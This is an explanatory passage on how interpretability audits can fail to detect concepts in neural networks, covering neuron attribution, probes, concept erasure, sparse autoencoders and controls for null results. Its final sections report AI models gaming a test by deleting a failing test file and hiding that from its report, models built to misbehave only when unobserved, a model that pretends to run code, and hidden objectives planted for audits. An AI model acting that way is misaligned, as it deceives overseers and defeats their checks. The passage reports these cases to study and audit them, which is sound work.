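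Interest in reading individual neurons revived in 2026. Arora and colleagues found about 200 neurons that nearly reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. They used an attribution method called RelP, which runs the network normally but holds some parts of each nonlinear step fixed when computing gradients. For example, it treats an activation function as multiplication by a constant, equal to the factor the function applied to that input.

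The example with two copies shows why this might help. For a dog, min(1, a + b) turns a sum of 2 into 1, which is the same as multiplying it by ½. If we hold that factor fixed, as RelP does for activation functions, each neuron scores ½ instead of zero. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in the same experiments.

Arora and colleagues tested their groups with two measures. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb, and let m₀ be its value when they set every neuron to its mean:

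faithfulness = (m with only the group intact − m₀) ÷ (m for the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the group ablated − m₀) ÷ (m for the full model − m₀)

This completeness is different from the property of the same name that conductance has. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is the more useful measure for an auditor, because it reveals copies outside the group. In min(1, a + b), if ablated neurons are set to zero instead of their means, the group containing only a has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because b alone still produces the full output. The 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures, so few backups for this task can have remained outside the group.

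In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire made a broader case in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives his preliminary figures for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and about 7 per cent have two related ones. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

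Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. He gave the example of a neuron for pointed objects that has a quite different role when it fires together with a representation of socks. If Cammarata's estimates hold, searching neurons for a concept will succeed more often than many researchers expected. But in Nanda's example the second role depends on a combination of activations, so an auditor could know every neuron's main role and still miss it.

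In one of the essay's demonstrations, Goodfire ablated a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Yavuz tested how much such demonstrations establish, using smaller models and different neurons.

Yavuz first gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the preference by 24 per cent. By the usual standards, the model seemed to be using these neurons to answer questions about capitals.

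But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, or with the average over such questions, changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their averages by 0.12. Like neuron K in the bank example, the neurons supplied a steady signal that the output depended on, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

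The zeroing and resampling results are compatible. Zeroing showed that the output depends on the neurons having roughly their normal activations, while resampling showed that it doesn't depend on how those activations vary between these questions. The neurons could still represent something that all the questions share, such as their format. A null result from resampling therefore applies only to the inputs that supplied the replacements. If the bank's auditor replaced women's activations only with those of other women, the test would show no effect even for a perfect detector of women.

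Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing random neurons never did.

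Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. A search that finds one group controlling an answer may therefore have missed another. The neurons' combined effects were usually somewhat smaller than the sum of their individual effects, which suggests partial redundancy. This fits Mueller's concession that causes in language models mostly have additive effects. But Yavuz chose the neurons partly for their individual effects, so the experiment was unlikely to include exact copies or neurons that matter only together.

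### What a null result means for each method

| Method | Meaning of a null result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | A tiny change to the neuron would not change the output | Neurons whose effect has reached a ceiling |
| Conductance | Little of the change from baseline to input passes through the neuron | Small shares spread over many neurons, and effects that need another baseline |
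| Zeroing one neuron | The output stays the same without it if the others can respond freely | Copies and backups |
| Mean or resampled values for one neuron | The output doesn't depend on how the neuron differs from its replacement values | Copies, backups and signals that all the sampled inputs share |
| Switching one neuron on | The neuron alone is not enough to produce the effect | Neurons that act only together |
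| Ablating a group | The rest of the network can produce the output without the group | Copies and backups outside the group |

A null result also applies only to the output and inputs that the auditor tested. In the small bank network, P and Q together identify every woman, but every method in the table would give them zero because the credit score does not depend on them.

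## Searching groups of neurons and learned directions

If a network encodes a concept jointly across several neurons, every test of individual neurons can miss it, so the bank's auditor also has to examine several neurons together. The auditor can start with a probe on a few chosen neurons, then try a linear probe followed by a non-linear probe on the whole layer, and finally train a sparse autoencoder, which learns directions without labels.

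### Probes on a few chosen neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, limiting each probe to at most *k* neurons. A single-neuron search corresponds to *k* = 1. If a search with *k* = 3 also finds nothing, it rules out codes that can be read from a weighted sum of two or three of the candidate neurons.

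In their clearest example, three neurons in one layer respond to the phrase "social security" but mostly not to either word alone. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so an auditor who scored it on a large body of text would reject it as a detector of the phrase. But the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from all other observed word combinations.

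The difficulty is again choosing which groups of neurons to test. Gurnee and colleagues tried several ways of ranking neurons, and also an algorithm that provably finds the best group for small *k*. To keep the computation manageable, they first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to find the best group only among those neurons.

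The filter can remove a neuron that would be useful to the probe. Suppose neuron M is a signal (1 for women and 0 for men) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and neuron N is the same noise without the signal. On their own, M has an AUC of 0.638 and N has an AUC of 0.5. But M − N is exactly 1 for women and 0 for men. Any filter that scores neurons separately would discard N, leaving the probe with only M.

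A probe with a small *k* also misses a concept that is spread thinly across the layer. In the earlier example of 1,024 neurons that share the concept equally, *k* neurons together separate women from men by √*k* ÷ 8 standard deviations. A probe on 16 neurons reaches an AUC of only 0.638, and it takes about 210 neurons to reach 0.9.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, show how much the choice of neurons can matter. They trained probes on GPT-2 to tell which sense of an ambiguous word, such as "bank", a sentence used. The probes were right 91.1 per cent of the time on neurons that responded very differently to the two senses, 68.9 per cent on random neurons, and 41.9 per cent, which is near chance, on neurons that responded similarly to both senses. Some gap is inevitable, because the researchers grouped the neurons by how well each one separated the senses. Still, an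 auditor who probed only the last group would have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish the senses.

Even a successful sparse probe may miss some relevant neurons. If two neurons are copies of each other, the probe needs only one of them, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons it finds and searching again. A developer who wants to erase a fact should do the same.

### When a linear probe can only guess

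A linear probe on the whole layer avoids the problem of choosing neurons. Its failure rules out weighted sums of any number of them, provided the auditor had enough data to find the best probe. For this step there is also an exact result on absence, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE*:

No linear probe beats the best constant guess if and only if every neuron's average activation is the same with and without the concept.

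"Beats" here means having a lower average loss, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. The usual losses for training linear probes, such as squared error and the logarithmic loss of logistic regression, are convex.

Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score for women is the score it would give to the women's average activations, and the same holds for men. If the average activations are equal, both groups have the same average score. With a convex loss, a constant guess of that average score does at least as well as scores that vary around it.

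For the other direction, let π be the share of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the lists of average activations for women and men. If logistic regression starts from the best constant guess, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is:

−π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If any average differs, the gradient is not zero, so a small step along the difference gives the probe a lower loss than the constant guess.

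The auditor can therefore make 1,024 comparisons of averages instead of searching over every possible linear probe. If the averages are equal in every comparison, logistic regression extracts no usable information about sex from the layer.

The result does not cover accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex loss. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for every woman, 0 for 90 per cent of men and 10 for the remaining men. The average is 1 for both sexes, so logistic regression on this neuron does no better than guessing. Yet a cut-off of 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of applicants correctly if half of them are women, and the neuron's AUC is 0.9. So the auditor still needs to score single neurons even if a linear probe on the whole layer finds nothing.

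It also covers only one layer. In the small bank network, the averages for women and men are equal in the first layer, but a linear probe can identify sex perfectly from the second.

### From a sample to the population

The theorem concerns averages over the whole population of applicants, but the auditor has only a sample. Suppose a layer of 1,024 neurons carries no information about sex, and each neuron varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. In a sample of 100 women and 100 men, a neuron's average for women will typically differ from its average for men by about √(2 ÷ 100) = 0.14 by chance. Together, these differences separate the women in the sample from the men by about √(1,024 × 0.02) = 4.5 standard deviations. This chance separation is larger than the real separation of 4 in the layer that shares the concept equally among its neurons, but it disappears for new applicants.

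The auditor can subtract the separation expected from chance, but the resulting estimate is still noisy. If the estimated separation is zero, the 95 per cent upper limit on the best direction's true AUC is 0.81 with 100 applicants of each sex and about 0.56 with 3,100 of each.

The opposite mistake is to make the averages equal in a sample and test the probe on that same sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the best logistic regression then gives every example the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 by construction. That AUC is not evidence of how the probe would perform on new data.

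He and colleagues also show that a concept can remain readable within subgroups when the overall averages are equal. The bank's first layer is an extreme case. When A is off, B is on for every woman and off for every man. When A is on, the pattern reverses, so the differences cancel out in the overall averages.

He and colleagues tested on chest X-rays whether a model's activations revealed that a patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes are strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After they equalised the overall averages, an attacker who saw only the activations did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still revealed who had a tube. The bank's auditor should likewise repeat the linear search within groups, such as applicants with similar incomes.

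### Erasing a concept from a layer

Belrose and colleagues developed the theorem to remove concepts. Their method, LEACE, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions along which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. It changes the activations less than any other linear edit that makes the averages equal. When they applied it to BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict the subject's gender better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

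Erasure lets an auditor test whether a network uses a concept without first finding the neurons that carry it. It also handles copies in the same layer, because it removes the linear information in all of them. To deal with backups in later layers, Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the average number of bits needed to predict each byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model relies heavily on this information.

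The size of the effect depends on how cleanly the method removes the concept. A similar method that does not adjust for correlations between activations raised the figure to 3.24, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to damage to other useful information. An older method had to remove 360 dimensions from a layer of BERT, compared with 17 for LEACE, and still left parts of speech partly readable.

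If erasing linear information about sex from every layer left the gap between women's and men's credit scores unchanged, the auditor could conclude that the network doesn't rely on that information to produce the gap. But the network could still be using information about sex that no linear probe can detect.

### A concept in the product of two neurons

Let X and Y be two neurons, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the other. The applicant is a woman if their product is +1 and a man if it is −1:

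| X | Y | XY | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | woman |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | woman |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | man |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | man |

X is +1 for half the women and half the men, and so is Y. Each neuron therefore averages 0 for both sexes and has no correlation or mutual information with sex. Because the averages are equal, the theorem applies, and no linear probe does better than a constant guess. But multiplying the two activations identifies every applicant's sex. The bank's neurons A and B encode sex in the same way, with different numbers for on and off.

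P and Q showed that two ReLU neurons in the next layer are enough to read this code, so an ordinary network could use information that a linear probe on this layer cannot detect.

The three codes below defeat different searches. The figures are AUCs with unlimited data:

| How the layer encodes sex | Best single neuron | Linear probe on the 16 neurons whose averages differ most | Linear probe on all neurons | Best non-linear probe |
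|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in 1,024 neurons | 0.535 | 0.638 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Signal and noise in M, noise alone in N | 0.638 | 0.638 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A non-linear probe that fails rules out codes such as the product only if training could have found them. These probes have no equivalent of comparing averages, and earlier experiments with BERT showed that they can miss information. If the concept were the product of ten neurons instead of two, any nine of them would carry no information about it, so a non-linear probe would have to combine all ten correctly before it did any better than chance.

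Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a layer could encrypt a concept. They leave open whether a network would learn to encode a protected attribute non-linearly if its developer erased the linear encoding throughout training. A regulator should therefore be more cautious about a linear test that finds no sign of a concept if the developer trained the network to pass that test.

### When the probe learns the concept itself

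A more powerful probe is more likely to find a concept that the network doesn't compute, because the probe can compute the concept itself. This can happen even when the probe reads only a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". A model might have separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer, and a probe could combine them even if the model never represented the combination.

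Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe had to memorise the tags word by word.

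| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The larger non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents them, since the probe could have memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity, which is unrelated to the class selectivity of neurons. They found that shrinking the probe's hidden layer improved selectivity, but adding dropout did not reliably improve it.

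The control also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

If a probe can learn the control task's random labels from a layer but can't predict the real concept, it is unlikely to have failed because it lacked capacity or was trained badly. The bank's auditor could check this by giving every occupation a random label and testing whether the probe can learn them. Success would not show that the probe could learn every other kind of code.

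*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its own probing method scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other checks suggested the opposite. A layer that clearly identifies each word makes any labelling of words easier to learn, so the score on a control task depends on both the probe and the layer.

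The control should test for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state will succeed. States from earlier in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all the states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the paper's main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position.

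### Information that a network doesn't need

A probe can also find information in the layer that plays no part in the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense couldn't help. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

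Probes identified the tense of new sentences about equally well whether or not the network's task required tense. In one design, accuracy was 82.8 per cent for networks that didn't need tense and 82.9 per cent for those that did, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Results were similar when probes identified whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. In a related experiment with that design, starting from random embeddings lowered the accuracy for tense from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, which is still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encoded properties that varied as random noise in their training data. The bank therefore can't argue that, because its network has no use for the concept of sex, the network must lack it.

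Probes can also respond to something that accompanies the concept, as Klein found with restaurant reviews. Klein also trained 70 probes to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses' biographies, using data in which most surgeons were men and most nurses were women. For one model, 65 of them were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best. But changing only the gender in a biography moved these probes' scores by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores. Most of the effect disappeared when Klein trained the probes on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated.

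The bank's auditor should therefore train the probe on a sample in which sex is unrelated to obvious substitutes such as part-time work.

### Missing features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, using only a few of them for each input. Each direction has its own neuron in the autoencoder, usually called a feature, and there are often many more features than neurons in the original layer. If *x* is the list of original activations, x̂ is the reconstruction and *aᵢ* is the activation of feature *i*, a common version minimises:

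‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. The auditor can then search the features for the concept as if they were neurons.

If an auditor has labels for a concept, searching an autoencoder's features rules out little that a thorough linear search has not. A standard feature applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a linear probe with the same weights and a suitable cut-off classifies as well as the feature does. However, an autoencoder can also suggest concepts that the auditor had no labels for.

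Autoencoders often have no feature for something the model has learned. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The absence of a feature for a borough therefore did not show that the model lacked information about it.

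Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that a simplified autoencoder generally fails to recover all the original features unless these are extremely sparse, meaning that almost never more than one is active at a time. In one of their examples, three features share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. The best autoencoder reports each feature's strength minus half the strength of the other two, or zero if that is negative:

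| Feature | True strength | Calculation | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 | 0 |

Part of this loss happens in the layer itself. The three directions cancel out, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same two activations, and it is impossible to tell from them whether feature 3 was active. The autoencoder also misses feature 2, even though the activations are enough to show that it is active. Every set of non-negative strengths that fits them gives feature 2 a strength of at least 0.2. The autoencoder would recover feature 2 perfectly if it were active alone, so an auditor should include some inputs in which the concept appears with as little else as possible.

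The sparsity penalty can also cause feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off for some examples because a more specific one activates instead. Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose a layer represents most dogs as *u* and poodles as *u* + *v*. With separate "dog" and "poodle" features along *u* and *v*, a poodle activates both at 1, for a total of 2. A single poodle feature along *u* + *v* reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower if the dog feature stays off for poodles. If half the dogs in the test images are poodles, the dog feature's AUC is then only 0.75, although a linear probe along *u* detects every dog.

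Features can also be too broad. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 per cent of the autoencoder features active for ambiguous words responded similarly to two different senses. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features had nearly the same share. One feature responded similarly to two senses of each of 232 words. An auditor looking for the concept of a riverbank might find only a feature for the word "bank", even though other neurons in the model distinguish the word's senses.

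Combining features can solve some of these problems. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove when one or several ReLU features could identify a concept exactly, though not whether training would find them. A single feature can do so only if a flat boundary separates all the examples of the concept from everything else. No such boundary exists for the product of X and Y, but these two features identify it together:

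ReLU(1 + X − Y) and ReLU(1 − X + Y)

Both features are on when X and Y are equal, and only one is on when they differ. An auditor would find no detector for women by searching the features one at a time, but would find a perfect one by looking for pairs that turn on together.

Requiring several features to be on together does not work for every concept. If some men's activations lie on the line segment between two women's activations, any ReLU features that are all on for both women are also all on for those men. The auditor would then have to try other combinations, such as treating an applicant as a woman if either of two features is on.

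## Measuring the miss rate and wording the result

Neuron searches, probes and sparse autoencoders can all miss a concept that a layer holds. Finding nothing is stronger evidence that the concept is absent when the search has a higher sensitivity, which is the share of present concepts it finds. The miss rate is the share it fails to find. An auditor can estimate both by running the same search on concepts already known to be present.

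### Positive controls

A positive control is a concept that the network demonstrably has. The auditor searches for it exactly as for the target, with the same scores, thresholds and number of labelled examples. The proof that the network has the concept must come from outside the search, usually from behaviour, such as naming dogs correctly. If the auditor picks controls from concepts that earlier searches found, the measured sensitivity will be close to 100 per cent, however poor the search is.

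Suppose the search finds all *n* controls. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 controls, this gives 0.139, so an auditor whose search finds all 20 still can't rule out that it misses about one concept in seven.

| Controls found | 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate |
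|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 18 of 20 | 28% |
| 19 of 20 | 22% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

The bound applies to the target only if the target is about as hard to find as the controls. Suppose a search finds 98 per cent of common concepts but only 20 per cent of rare ones. With 20 common controls, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding them all. The auditor would then report a miss rate of at most 14 per cent for a rare target that the search misses 80 per cent of the time.

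In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use artificial data to show how large this effect can be. They built activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and checked how many of the features four types of autoencoder recovered. When all the features were equally common, the best type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 examples to 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three types 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent features. An auditor who tested TopK only on equally common features would have put its miss rate at 0.1 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in the more realistic version.

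All four types nevertheless reconstructed the realistic data about equally well, accounting for 71 per cent of its variance, so an auditor needs controls even when reconstruction is good. The auditor should also train several autoencoders and record how often each control turns up, because the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights, and found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared.

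If few natural concepts resemble the target, researchers can plant some, but the method of planting matters. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours, reports that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and that more effective training against confessing made audits harder still. A concept that a network learned by itself could be harder to find than any planted one.

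The person running the search should not know which concepts are planted, because someone who knows a concept is there may keep adjusting the threshold until some neuron passes. In 2025, Anthropic followed this principle on a larger scale when it trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it blind.

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, could supply many controls. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it with a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and its output depends directly on these concepts. An auditor could choose controls from the library that match the target concept in frequency and abstractness. But the training favours separate representations of concepts, so a search would probably find them more easily there than in an ordinary model.

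### Negative controls

A negative control is a network that lacks the concept. If the search finds the concept anyway, that is a false positive.

Until recently, nobody could be confident that a large language model lacked a particular kind of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they rated each answer separately. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about those topics.

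The researchers released the models, so an auditor can test a search on a nearly matched pair. A good search should find the hazardous knowledge in the unfiltered model but not in the filtered one. The auditor has to choose the inputs carefully, because the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. If the labelled examples spell out the knowledge, a probe could find it in both models.

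Random networks take less work to set up. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

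The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on B random networks. If K of them score at least as high as the trained network, then:

p = (1 + K) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048. In a comparison with 100 random copies of BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of the trained network, but they didn't do significantly better there than in the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better in the trained network only in the middle layers.

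An auditor should not take a failed test as evidence that the concept is absent. A random network preserves much of the information in its input, so a trained layer can fail because the random ones also do well. The paper warns that BERT's other layers don't lack information about parts of speech. In its example from Pythia 160M, a small language model, linear probes on the embeddings of place names explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates, and still explained 38 per cent after random layers had processed the embeddings. Comparing a network with random ones therefore measures what training added, which may be little even when the concept is easy to read from the network.

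False positives are more likely for concepts that a single word can reveal, such as "dog", than for concepts such as sarcasm. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia models. Another language model wrote explanations of the features, and in many settings these predicted the features' activity about equally well for both versions. But the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words. Unlike the trained networks' features, they did not become more complex in later layers.

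### How much a null result changes the odds

Let *s* be the search's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. A null result has probability 1 − s if the concept is present and 1 − f if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, a null result changes the odds that the concept is present as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose 100 networks have the concept and 100 don't, and the false-positive rate is 5 per cent. A search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds nothing in 10 of the networks that have the concept and in 95 of those that don't. The concept is therefore present in 10 of the 105 null results, or about 10 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the search misses the concept in 80 networks, so the concept is present in 80 of the 175 null results, or about 46 per cent. That is only slightly below the 50 per cent chance before the search.

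The result also depends on how likely the concept was beforehand:

| Sensitivity | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 46% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Networks often encode properties that their task doesn't require, as the experiments with verb tense showed, so even odds may be too low a starting estimate for a concept that the inputs reveal. If the starting estimate is 90 per cent, a null result from a search with a sensitivity of 0.9 still leaves about an even chance that the network encodes the concept.

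The false-positive rate has little effect on the conclusion from a null result. Increasing it from 5 to 20 per cent raises the 10 per cent in the example only to 11 per cent. It matters much more when the search finds something, because a positive result multiplies the odds by *s* ÷ *f*, which is 18 with 5 per cent false positives and 4.5 with 20 per cent.

Sensitivity also depends on the claim. A full search with enough data will rarely miss a single neuron that detects the concept. But the same search may miss most of the time when the claim is that the layer represents the concept in any form, because failing to find a concept encoded jointly by several neurons then counts as a miss. So the controls have to match the claim as well as the concept.

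An auditor can multiply the factors from two searches only if one search missing the concept doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. If two independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 0.9, both find nothing, a 50 per cent chance that the network has the concept falls to about 1 per cent. If the two searches always miss the same concepts, the chance stays at about 10 per cent, the same as after one search. A neuron search and a linear probe on the same layer share labels and activations, and both miss concepts encoded as, for example, the product of two neurons' activations.

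### Behavioural tests and brief fine-tuning

Some checks don't depend on the layer. In a behavioural test, the auditor gives the network a task that requires the concept. Failure is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because the network may use it only in situations the auditor didn't test.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models with this problem. Each misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing out the behaviour without those instructions, generating 100 answers per model with each method. In these answers, the five models misbehaved no more often than five control models without a hidden behaviour.

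Behavioural tests can also give false positives. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a standard four-option test of hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Fine-tuning can reveal what ordinary prompts don't, because a model should learn to show a behaviour sooner if it already has it. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned their models on open examples of each behaviour but updated only a random fraction of the trainable weights. They then compared the result with fine-tuning all of them:

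recovered share = behaviour score with some weights ÷ behaviour score with all weights

For most behaviours, updating 3 to 10 per cent of the weights best separated the models from their controls. When too few weights were updated, no model learned anything, and when all of them were updated, the controls learned the behaviour too. The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes pretends to have run computer code. Updating 5 per cent of the weights recovered 64 per cent of this behaviour. It did not recover any lashing out in anger or recommending of hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model.

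But fine-tuning can also miss hidden behaviours. When Kane and colleagues trained each of the five models on each of the five behaviours, updating 5 per cent of the weights, even the model with hidden laziness was hard to train to be lazy. They also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method tests for behaviours, so it could miss a concept that a network represents but doesn't act on.

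To show that a model lacks some knowledge, a developer can fine-tune it on unrelated text, which cannot teach that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models treated by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. Both did well on behavioural tests of safety. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the models with circuit breaking quickly regained the hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models did not. Circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without removing it, which the behavioural tests alone could not have revealed.

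### How Anthropic worded a null result

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a coding session in which researchers searched for an internal feature and didn't find it. The model was asked to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. When its solution broke another test, it deleted the file containing that test and didn't mention the deletion in its final report. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was internally representing how a grader would judge this.

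The researchers used two methods to look for awareness of a grader. The first turns activations into descriptions in words, and these mentioned a grader for about 10 per cent of the tokens in the session. The second, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), had active features related to knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. The researchers wrote that "we do not find SAE evidence for grader awareness specifically". They suspected that the autoencoder was at fault, perhaps because it was too small to have learned the feature.

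This wording is good because it names the method and the exact concept, and describes the outcome of the search without claiming anything about the model. The researchers also report the contrary evidence from the second method. Without that method, they would have had only the null result, and someone could have carelessly summarized it as "the model was not thinking about grading".

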